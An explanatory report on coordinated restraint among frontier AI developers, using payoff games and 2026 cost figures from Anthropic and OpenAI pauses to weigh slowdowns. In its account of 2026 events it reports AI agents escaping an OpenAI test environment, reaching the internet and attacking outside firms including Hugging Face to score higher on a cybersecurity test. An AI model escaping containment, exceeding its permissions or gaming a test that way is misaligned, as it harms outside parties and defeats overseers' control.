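# Making coordination among AI developers cheaper: what restraint costs and how governments can reduce the cost

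## What is coordinated restraint, and why does it rarely happen unaided?

Restraint is any choice by a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) to develop, use or release more capable AI later or more slowly than it could. Restraint is coordinated when several developers slow down together, each on the understanding that the others will do the same. Coordinated restraint matters most among frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A company can slow down alone, but it risks losing revenue and its place at the frontier to rivals that carry on.

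Developers need large amounts of computing power, or compute, to train, test and run frontier models. The chips come from a very specific supply chain, and Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, thinks this gives significant leverage to anyone trying to limit development. The matter is urgent because of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors, which then speed up the next round. By June 2026 Anthropic's model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If models built their successors entirely by themselves, the risk of humans losing control might rise, and the methods for securing and monitoring models would matter much more, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

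A developer can hold back at several points. It can delay training. Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to an announcement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). It can limit AI's use in AI research. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before using it to research the next one's capabilities, according to the Argentine newspaper La Nación in *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. It can withhold a finished model from release, as Anthropic was doing in April 2026 with Claude Mythos, which could find and exploit hidden flaws in widely used software. Or it can pause training, as OpenAI did after a security incident in July.

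Pacing, a milder aim than pausing, means deliberately moderating how fast the most capable AI advances without necessarily stopping it. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, uses "slowing down" more broadly, to include moving money and researchers from dangerous lines of work into others.

### The events of 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause. The company wrote that slowing the technology, if that were possible, "would likely be a good thing" (quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). The following month AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a closed OpenAI test environment, reached the internet and attacked at least two outside companies, including the AI company Hugging Face, to score higher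 on a cybersecurity test. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, this was the first time a leading AI developer had verifiably lost control of its own model in a formal test. By the end of July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing down. OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on the attack on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

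On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons: AI's growing part in building its successors, and the Hugging Face incident, which he thought a more capable group of agents could have turned into a catastrophe. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, backed him the same day. But President Trump refused a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* saw the proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI, according to Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*. On 29 September five developers and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord, which Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described as leaving them to police themselves. Amodei signed it but called it only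 "a start". He then set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

### A game with two developers

A simple game shows how companies can all prefer a slowdown and still not get one. Two developers each choose whether to slow down or race, without knowing the other's choice. The table shows what one developer receives for each combination of choices, in two versions of the game.

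| Outcome for one developer | Symbol | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | a | 8 | 8 |
| It slows down alone | b | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | c | 10 | 6 |
| Both race | d | 4 | 4 |

The payoffs are illustrative, not measured. Each combines everything a developer cares about: revenue, competitive position, and the chance of a disaster that would hurt it along with everyone else.

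In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the rival slows down, racing yields 10 and slowing yields 8. If the rival races, racing yields 4 and slowing yields 0. So both race and get 4 each, though each would get 8 if both slowed down.

A stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while each can catch a rabbit alone. In the table, only the payoff for racing alone changes, from 10 to 6, for instance because the lone racer is exposed to the danger of what it builds. Slowing down is then each developer's best choice if it is confident enough that the other will slow down too.

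How confident it must be follows from a short calculation. Let p be the probability that the rival slows down. Slowing is then worth p × a + (1 − p) × b on average, and racing is worth p × c + (1 − p) × d. Slowing is at least as good as racing when

p × (a − c) ≥ (1 − p) × (d − b)

The left side is the advantage of joining a rival who slows, and the right side is the loss from slowing while the rival races, each weighted by its probability. Where a is greater than c, solving for p gives the confidence threshold, the lowest probability that the rival will slow down at which slowing down is also one's own best choice:

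p* = (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b))

In the stag hunt, the threshold probability that the rival will slow is 4 / (2 + 4), or 2/3. At that probability, slowing and racing both have an expected payoff of about 5.3. In the dilemma, a − c is negative, so racing is better however confident a developer is that its rival will slow. Racing is ahead by 4 points if the rival is certain to race and by 2 points if the rival is certain to slow.

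The cost of restraint, d − b, is what a developer loses by slowing down instead of racing when its rivals race. It matters in both games, but trust that rivals will slow down too can outweigh it only in the stag hunt.

Even in a stag hunt, companies that are already racing have reason to keep racing. Each sees the other racing, puts the probability of a slowdown well below two-thirds, and keeps racing, which confirms the other's estimate. Both are acting rationally, since neither gains by changing course alone. Coordination is harder with more players. Suppose a developer has four rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of slowing down, and a single racer is enough to spoil the slowdown. The chance that all four slow down is 0.9⁴, or just under 66%, which is below the two-thirds threshold even though each rival is very likely to cooperate.

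### What can change the result

Anything that makes coordination easier has to change one of the terms in the formula. Some mechanisms change p, a developer's confidence that its rival will slow down. Common knowledge of the risks (everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on), mutual promises, and verification that lets outsiders establish whether a developer is keeping to a limit can all make a rival's slowdown more credible. In the stag hunt, raising p from 50% to 80% makes slowing the better choice, because the value of slowing rises from 4 to 6.4 while the value of racing rises only from 5 to 5.6. In the dilemma, racing remains the better choice after the same rise, with a value of 8.8.

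Other mechanisms reduce what a developer loses by slowing down. A limit that gives up little revenue, or that a developer can drop quickly once it catches a rival cheating, raises b, the payoff from slowing alone. If b rises from 0 to 2, the stag hunt's threshold drops from 2/3 to 1/2. In the dilemma, racing still yields 2 points more than slowing whatever the rival does, so reducing the loss is not enough by itself.

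To escape the dilemma, someone must cut the gain from racing alone below the value of slowing together. A penalty that takes 4 points from a lone racer lowers c from 10 to 6 and turns the dilemma into the stag hunt in the table. A penalty of 3 also produces a stag hunt, but with a higher threshold, 4/5. A penalty of less than 2 leaves the dilemma in place. Once the penalty is large enough, promises and checks begin to matter, because a developer that is confident enough that the other will slow does better by slowing too. Verification can also reduce the gain from racing alone, because the sooner outsiders discover a lone racer, the less time it has to benefit.

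### Slowing alone and slowing together

Carlsmith distinguishes restraint that one actor can exercise alone from restraint by several actors who slow down because of dealings with each other or with an outside authority, such as a regulator. He describes two ways to exercise restraint alone. An actor that is ahead can "burn a lead" by using its margin for safety work without falling behind. An actor can also drop out of the race and accept that others will overtake it, perhaps because it refuses to be the one that causes a catastrophe, or because it wants to follow the policy it hopes everyone in its position would follow.

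An actor that burns a lead gives up little in the game, since b stays close to d while the lead lasts. A lead is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability, and at the frontier it is short. In the announcement that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Carlsmith points out that racing to build up a lead and then spending it on safety does not solve this either, because if everyone tries it, nobody gets far enough ahead. An actor that drops out has all the time it wants, but it reduces the danger only through whatever its published safety research does for those still racing.

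Individual restraint still has advantages. A company can act without anyone's permission and without creating a central authority over AI, which Carlsmith counts among the main dangers of collective schemes. Amodei also expects a company's example to influence rivals more than the two-developer game allows. In what he calls a "race to the top", a company that adopts a responsible practice attracts recruits and customers, and its competitors copy the practice to keep up. Where that happens, the benefits of restraint offset the disadvantages, and b rises. This seems likeliest with practices that barely slow a company down, because rivals can exploit a delay of several months before they have a reason to copy it.

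Carlsmith is more hopeful about collective restraint within one country than between countries. A national government can bind all its companies at once, and governments ordinarily deal with problems that private actors will not coordinate to solve. No such authority exists over countries, and he is not sure that anyone should want one.

### Dilemma or stag hunt

Whether governments and companies need penalties or mainly assurance depends on which game they are playing. Carlsmith thinks people are too quick to assume it is a prisoner's dilemma. He imagines two countries racing to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. There is a 50% chance of human extinction if your country builds it first and a 60% chance if the other does, so if the other country rushes, you have good reason to rush too. But if neither rushes, the eventual risk is 10%. Rushing while the other country holds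 back then adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and building superintelligence first may not be worth that.

On a scale where extinction is 0 and a world order led by your own country is 1, rushing alone is worth 0.5, and a joint slowdown is worth 0.9 times the value of a shared order. Rushing is therefore the better choice only if your own order is more than 1.8 times as good as the shared one. Some leaders may believe that, but it is a much stronger belief than preferring to win.

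*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a teacher of philosophy, generalizes the point. Let q be the probability that whoever wins the race loses control of its AI, W the value of winning with control intact, and D the size of the loss if control fails. If nobody builds, the payoff is zero. The essay assumes that losing to a rival is as bad as winning is good, and that two racers are equally likely to come first. Building alone is worth (1 − q) × W − q × D, which is negative once q exceeds W / (W + D). Above that threshold, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. The threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, and 50% if the two are equal in size.

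Putting these payoffs into the confidence threshold gives p* = (1 − q) × W / (q × D). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, a developer that sees a 10% risk of catastrophe must be certain that its rival will hold back, while one that sees a 20% risk needs only 44% confidence. A modest change in developers' estimates of the danger can therefore greatly change how much they must trust one another. The essay also correctly notes that the harm of losing the race never turns a stag hunt into a dilemma. But that harm still raises the threshold by making it worse to hold back while a rival races, so fear of a rival's secret project can keep both sides racing even though both would be better off if they held back.

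Grace reached the same structure in 2022 with cruder numbers. Each player owns ten units, building costs one, and a lone builder takes the other's ten. If any building carries a 50% chance of destroying everything, then a player can expect −1 on average from building alone, −6 if both build, −10 from holding back alone, and 0 if neither builds. The best move is to do whatever the other player does, and holding back is the better choice only for a player who is more than 4/5 confident that the other will hold back too. If the chance of destruction is below 45%, the game is an ordinary arms race.

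Grace also gives a case in which slowing alone is best even against a rival who races at full speed. In this case, uncontrolled AI carries a 7% chance of doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future, and half of one side's safety work carries over to the other. A player who puts everything into safety gives up any chance of winning but makes the winner so much safer that the player does better than by racing. Grace calls the model flawed in many ways, but it shows that restraint can benefit the side that slows down when safety research spreads easily. The table leaves out this possibility by giving slowing alone a zero.

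*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, makes the opposing case. It models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The model assumes that exactly one country will build artificial general intelligence, AI that can substitute for human thinking on most economic and military tasks, so it excludes the possibility that neither does. When the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of haste, countries tend to accelerate. When the risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The reasoning is close to Carlsmith's, but the two differ on how large the advantage and the danger are, and on how much of the danger a joint slowdown would remove.

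Several things would make the real situation a dilemma, with c above a. The prize for racing alone could be very large, for example if a few months' lead brought lasting economic or military dominance. The decision-makers could think the danger is small, or that it is small if they build the AI themselves. Carlsmith notes that each competitor may expect its own AI to be safer. They could also bear only part of the harm, or bear it late. Grace grants that risky AI might be good for the people who choose to build it if the harm takes time to arrive and they care a great deal about scientific success.

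Companies probably face something closer to the dilemma than these models of superintelligence suggest. The models treat development as a single decisive choice, but a company decides only about its next AI system, which adds a little to the total danger and a lot to next year's revenue. Each decision can have the payoffs of a dilemma even if every company would reject the whole sequence.

Some players fit neither a stag hunt nor a prisoner's dilemma. Carlsmith gives the example of an actor that does not believe the risk is real. Unlike a player in a stag hunt, it races whatever others do. Unlike a player in a prisoner's dilemma, it prefers everyone racing to everyone slowing (in the table's symbols, its d is greater than its a). Promises from rivals would not persuade such an actor to slow. It would slow only if it changed its mind about the danger, or if penalties or inducements were large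 enough to make racing unattractive.

Even people who accept the danger can doubt that a joint slowdown is worth 8 against 4, since delay postpones cures and other benefits. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would end both risks, a delay is still worthwhile as long as each year of it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this would be easy to achieve for a few years, though perhaps not for decades. Amodei thinks the value of delay depends on what developers can do with the time. A slowdown in 2023 made little sense to him because developers could have learned little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. He thinks an extra year or two now, spent on alignment (getting models to act as their makers intend),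 could greatly reduce the risk.

### Has restraint worked before?

Many people dismiss a slowdown before considering any game theory, because they believe nobody can hold back a valuable technology. Grace argued against that assumption, and reported that at the time even people who feared extinction from AI rarely considered slowing it down. They would spend enormous effort on the technical problem of making AI safe, but dismiss coordination as too ambitious.

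Grace's main evidence is a list of technologies that societies have slowed out of caution or ethical concern despite their apparent value. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nuclear energy, genetically modified food and geoengineering have moved more slowly than they could have. Countries have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of people, even though they have no explicit agreement against it and it might make them more competitive. Economic incentives can be surprisingly weak even when nobody objects to a technology. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

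Grace also questions whether coordination has to mean a world treaty that everyone is tempted to break. People everywhere avoid eating sand because they know it is bad for them. They keep other shared habits because breaking them would bring shame or look odd. If building a certain kind of AI were plainly bad for whoever built it, good information might be enough to stop most people.

The list shows that restraint is possible, but it is weaker evidence that frontier developers will manage it unaided. Regulators, ethics boards and criminal law caused much of the slowing. A researcher in China, for example, went to prison for editing the genes of babies. The closest precedent for self-restraint is early research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The scientists themselves organised a moratorium and then drew up guidelines that prohibited certain experiments,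 but they were not running companies with investors to answer to. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the US stock market now depends on expectations about AI, and a developer that slows down has to explain the loss to its shareholders.

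## What does slowing down cost an AI company?

A developer that slows down alone earns less from models that reach customers late, and its rivals gain on it. Chips it has already paid for may stand idle, researchers may leave, and investors may sell their shares. In the two-developer game, these losses account for the difference between the 4 points a developer gets when both race and the 0 it gets when it slows alone. Anthropic and OpenAI both held back some of their work in the second half of 2026, so that difference can now be compared with real figures.

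### What Anthropic and OpenAI held back

Amodei announced Anthropic's measures on 30 November. The company postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. No incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if the safety work has not progressed enough by January, according to the Reuters report in BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Customers can still buy the current models, as Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

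Anthropic is also withholding new frontier models from general release until it improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) lists this among steps that Amodei calls experiments rather than permanent commitments. The 14-day wait before a new model can be used to help improve its successors applies only to models that advance the frontier, and safety and security work is exempt.

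The last measure is reassigning staff. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Most of the first group came from the teams for pretraining, reinforcement learning (a later stage, in which a model learns from rewards) and inference (running finished models).

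Most of Anthropic's business continued as usual. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by a software developer, points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing. The company released two more models ten days before its shares began trading on 19 November.

OpenAI's pauses were shorter, but one of them halted more work. On 18 August the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as OpenAI described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). During this pause it also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's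 *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

The known loss was mostly time. The August pause stopped some of OpenAI's training for two weeks, and the second pause stopped all its frontier training for 11 days. Neither covered the models OpenAI was already selling. By late November the company had GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the halted model, according to the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI. The halt therefore kept a better model from customers for two months at most.

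### Lost position

Amodei measures Anthropic's loss from the delay in time rather than money. In a passage that Lotz quotes, he wrote that six weeks is "very substantial" because leads at the frontier are so short. If Anthropic leads a rival by three months (13 weeks) and the rival does not slow down too, a six-week delay uses up 46% of that lead. Against a Chinese developer 6 to 12 months behind, it uses up 12% to 23%. Anthropic had earlier held back its Mythos model from February to June. In a post that Tech Trenches quotes, Amodei later wrote that this had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

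A company that pauses for six weeks resumes at its old speed with its rivals six weeks closer, and it regains its lead only if it speeds up or they slow down. A delay of the same length loses a company more ground as progress speeds up. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an Associated Press report published by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, a rival that keeps working for six weeks makes about as much progress as it would have made in twelve weeks a year ago.

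The actual loss may be less than six weeks, because a company that delays pretraining keeps preparing for it. Anthropic is using the time to improve its pretraining data and reinforcement learning environments, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. This work is meant to improve alignment, but some of it would have been necessary anyway.

The 14-day wait delays research by much less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose a new model makes capability research s times as fast. Over the 14 days the company loses 14 × (s − 1) days of work at the old speed, which takes 14 × (1 − 1/s) days to make up at the new speed. If the whole doubling that METR found came equally from four new models a year, s would be about 1.19. Each wait would then set Anthropic back a little over two days, for a total of about nine days a year.

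If a single model doubled the speed of research, the time lost to one wait would rise to seven days. The measure therefore causes little delay now, but would cause more as recursive self-improvement came closer, which is when it would matter most. The Reuters report in BNN Bloomberg presents the short wait as a sign of pressure from investors, since Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

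### Lost revenue

Customers seem to react quickly when a developer's models fall behind. Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third, according to a German investors' page, *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026). Quarterly growth fell from 147% to 47%. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share prospectus, Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the slower growth partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's.

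Anthropic took in about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter. A six-week delay in pretraining would lose it about $1.6 billion in revenue (6 × $1.3 billion × 0.2), assuming that the delay makes its next model six weeks late, that the model would add 20% to revenue, and that existing sales continue unchanged. The 20% is a guess, so the table shows the loss for different values of it and of the other assumptions.

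| Added revenue from the new model | Delay | Customers lost | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 weeks | none | $0.8 billion |
| 20% | 6 weeks | none | $1.6 billion |
| 45% | 6 weeks | none | $3.5 billion |
| 20% | 12 weeks | none | $3.1 billion |
| 20% | 6 weeks | 5% of revenue for a year | $5.0 billion |

If customers accounting for 5% of revenue switch to a rival for a year, Anthropic loses $3.4 billion, more than twice what it loses from the late release itself. These losses would be larger if the company keeps growing until the model comes out. One analyst sees yearly revenue running at nearly $90 billion, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up*, and at that level the loss in the second row would rise to $2.1 billion.

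Anthropic recovers little of this money, because most of its customers pay by usage and it cannot simply make the same sale six weeks later. The loss recurs with each later model if they are all six weeks late as well, but it is limited to the first model if the company makes up the time.

Anthropic can afford all of these losses. The largest is about 7% of a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, and the company held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to prospectus figures Mowshowitz gives. A developer with less cash would find the same delay harder to afford.

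### Idle computing power

Developers must decide years in advance how much computing power to buy, Dario Amodei said in December 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Anthropic Chief Dario Amodei warns of AI bubble*. Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft "regardless of actual usage", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by Mowshowitz. Its commitments for all infrastructure total $900.9 billion (EconoTimes, 2026). NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that many of these costs are fixed while revenue depends on usage, so slower growth could leave the company short of cash. Because a delay wouldn't reduce the fixed costs, most of the revenue lost would be lost profit.

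One contract shows how much idle capacity could cost. Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the promised capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If all of it stood idle for six weeks, Anthropic would waste about $4.3 billion, more than the loss from a late model in most rows of the table. If a tenth stood idle for that long, the waste would be about $430 million.

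A developer can't make up for idle chip time later, because chips lose value as faster and cheaper ones arrive. But a developer that stops training can use the same chips to serve customers or do safety research, so it wastes only the chip time it can't redirect. A pause in training is therefore far cheaper than a shutdown. If Anthropic also stopped serving customers for six weeks, it would lose $7.8 billion in revenue at the third-quarter rate while still paying for the chips.

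### Staff

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so the latest group to move to safety work is about 2% of the company. Anthropic gives up a larger share than that of its capability research, because the group comes from the teams that build the models and includes some of their leaders. That research will happen later or not at all, but the people can return to it. Their safety work also keeps its value. Mathur reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and a company with valuable secrets would want much of that work done even if it were racing.

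Resignations are harder to reverse, since a researcher who joins a rival takes years of knowledge with them. A slowdown might drive away people who came to work on the most capable models, but racing can drive staff away too, as in the breaks that Nolan describes. Several prominent safety researchers turned against Anthropic in 2026, some because they thought it had pushed the industry towards recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety, spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its offices on the day its shares began trading.

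### Investors

Anthropic's shares rose on the day Amodei announced the delay. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that they were up about 8% at $98.85 in early trading, and WPXI reports that they closed up 15.9% at $106.45. One day's price is poor evidence that investors reward restraint.

Other news pushed the shares up at the same time. The index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, so funds that track them had to buy the shares. According to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose*, investors had also heard reports of a coming announcement about encryption and speculation that November's revenue had beaten expectations. Shares in other AI companies were recovering too.

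Anthropic had already disclosed in its prospectus on 26 October that it had delayed pretraining a frontier model by more than a month. Its share price was also volatile, and by the Friday before the essay it had risen 24% from its low two days earlier. Tech Trenches concludes only that investors did not treat the six-week delay as a cost, but even that goes too far, since the shares might have risen more without the delay.

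A fall in the share price can be temporary, but it does lasting harm if the company has to raise money while the price is low or if employees paid in shares leave. Anthropic is better protected from shareholder pressure than most companies. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its founders control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and as a public benefit corporation it must weigh its stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. A developer whose investors could replace its managers would have less freedom to slow down. Anthropic has also warned investors that safety measures may slow its progress relative to competitors and hurt revenue growth.

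### Can restraint pay for itself?

A company may recover some of the cost of slowing down through greater customer trust, easier recruitment and fewer accidents. The evidence on customers is thin. MarketBeat suggests that stronger safeguards could support trust in Anthropic's models, but if Mowshowitz's explanation for the third quarter's slower growth is correct, customers also pay close attention to quality.

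Avoiding accidents could be worth far more than the revenue lost in a short delay. Anthropic's market value was about $1.42 trillion at the close on 30 November. Suppose a serious accident would cut that by 10%, or $142 billion. A delay that costs $1.6 billion would then pay for itself if it reduced the chance of such an accident by about 1.1 percentage points. However, a company that slows down alone makes only its own models safer. Boston 25 News reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* that Anthropic told investors a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic's business. Each developer therefore benefits from the others' caution without bearing the cost, so each has reason to be less careful than would be best for all of them.

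Amodei's "race to the top" is a response to this problem. Anthropic has hired many people who joined because of one of its responsible practices, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Amodei writes that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always take much more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the method, but in his review of Amodei's essay he points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to cite its values, so other companies may overestimate how much those values matter in hiring.

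Suppose recruits and customers move t points from a developer that races alone to one that slows alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing alone then yields 10 − t and slowing alone yields t. If t is 1, racing is still better whatever the rival does. If t is 3, racing alone yields 7, less than the 8 from slowing together, so the dilemma becomes a stag hunt with a confidence threshold of 1/2. To end the dilemma, the shift must exceed 2 points, half of what each developer gains when both slow instead of racing.

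Practices that cost a company little can plausibly spread this way. Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside the company with access close to an employee's, and OpenAI then made the same promise. Mowshowitz notes that both have still stopped short of full access because they have trade secrets to protect. A delay of several weeks costs much more to copy. On the day Amodei announced his, OpenAI published its own essay asking every frontier developer to commit to keeping superintelligence under control, but it set no numerical threshold or timetable, according to Tech Trenches.

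Amodei admits that a company has more influence when it leads, but that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic, by racing towards superintelligence to set an example, gives others a reason to race too, and that it could set the same example from second place. Amodei grants in a footnote that the approach works to some extent from behind, though less powerfully. They disagree about how much extra influence a lead brings and how much it speeds up rivals, and neither offers measurements. If a lead matters as much as Amodei thinks, a company that falls behind after a long delay also loses some of its influence over the others.

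### What developers promise to do if rivals carry on

Developers have become less willing to commit in their written safety policies to holding back alone. Anthropic used to promise that it would delay developing or releasing models that could pose a catastrophic risk. In 2026 it made that promise conditional, and it now holds back only while it believes it has "a significant lead", according to an Axios report quoted in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*. Anthropic argued in the new policy that if one developer paused alone, the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused could no longer continue its own safety research. PC Gamer quotes the passage in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. OpenAI had already taken a similar position in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, where it reserved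 the right to adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

The reasoning is sound for a company that expects less careful rivals to overtake it, but the change also affects what those rivals can expect. They could once count on Anthropic to hold back a dangerous model however close the race was, but now they can count on that only while Anthropic is well ahead. Since leads at the frontier are short, the new promise is weakest in the close races that leading companies are usually in.

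Anthropic's conduct since then has been mixed. In June it called for a coordinated slowdown without offering to pause alone, and four days later it released its Claude Fable 5 model, according to The Next Web. In October, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, it told investors that any measures to pace development beyond embedded evaluators had to be industry-wide, and that it would lose to its rivals without AI-driven research. But five weeks later it announced that it was delaying its next model without waiting for other developers, though it can resume whenever it judges its own safety work sufficient.

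## What does slowing down cost a country, and does agreement with rivals change the sum?

When a government slows its AI developers, its people wait longer for the benefits of AI, investors have less reason to build there, and rival countries catch up. An agreement with those rivals protects the country's lead, but it can lengthen the wait for benefits such as new medicines, because the rivals slow down too.

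### Lives lost to delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing, so if it is delayed, people will die whom it could have saved. About 62 million people die each year.

His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching then lengthens the average life if

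(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97%. That threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the break-even risk would be 33%.

A slowdown only postpones the launch, so Bostrom's calculations about timing are more relevant. In these, each year of waiting gives safety researchers time to reduce the risk, but more people die of ordinary causes before the launch. The best delay is usually less than ten years, and if the initial risk is low it is often best to launch at once. The best delay is shorter when safety research is very fast, because the danger soon falls, and also when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little.

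If launching today carried a 20% risk of killing everyone, a year's delay would have to cut that risk by about 2 percentage points to improve an average person's chance of survival. Bostrom assumes that 1 person in 40 dies each year before the launch. An average person would then have an 80% chance of surviving an immediate launch, and a 0.975 × (1 − r) chance of surviving a year's wait followed by a launch with risk r. Waiting gives the better chance if r is below about 18%.

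But Bostrom's death rate of 1 in 40 a year is too high for a short delay. About 62 million people die each year, which is about 0.75% of the world's population and less than a third of Bostrom's rate. At the actual rate, a one-year delay needs to cut the risk by only 0.6 percentage points to be worthwhile, which is within the range Carlsmith reached by a similar method.

In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best course is to reach artificial general intelligence quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully, whereas Amodei wants the extra time now. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest at the start of the pause, when researchers can study the system itself. They could also use tests to decide whether to launch early or keep waiting.

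In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. He warns in a note to the forum version that choosing the best timing overall would require considering other important factors. A commenter in the online discussion of the paper objects that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and predicts that people will quote it in favour of acceleration anyway. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for acceleration, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

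Considering future generations could strengthen or weaken the case for slowing down. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that superintelligence might protect humanity from other dangers, such as engineered diseases, so delaying it prolongs exposure to them. But delay reduces the total risk if AI accounts for a large enough share of it.

The number of lives a country would lose by slowing down depends on what its rivals do. If the United States slowed down and China did not, Americans might still get new treatments from China, perhaps a year late. If both countries slowed down for five years, everyone would wait five years. At today's death rate, about 310 million people worldwide would die in that time, though superintelligence would not have saved all of them.

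### Output and investment

The economic benefits that a slowdown would interrupt are still small. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had raised US output by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. Such a large investment boom has added so little because most of the money goes on imports. Furman found the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

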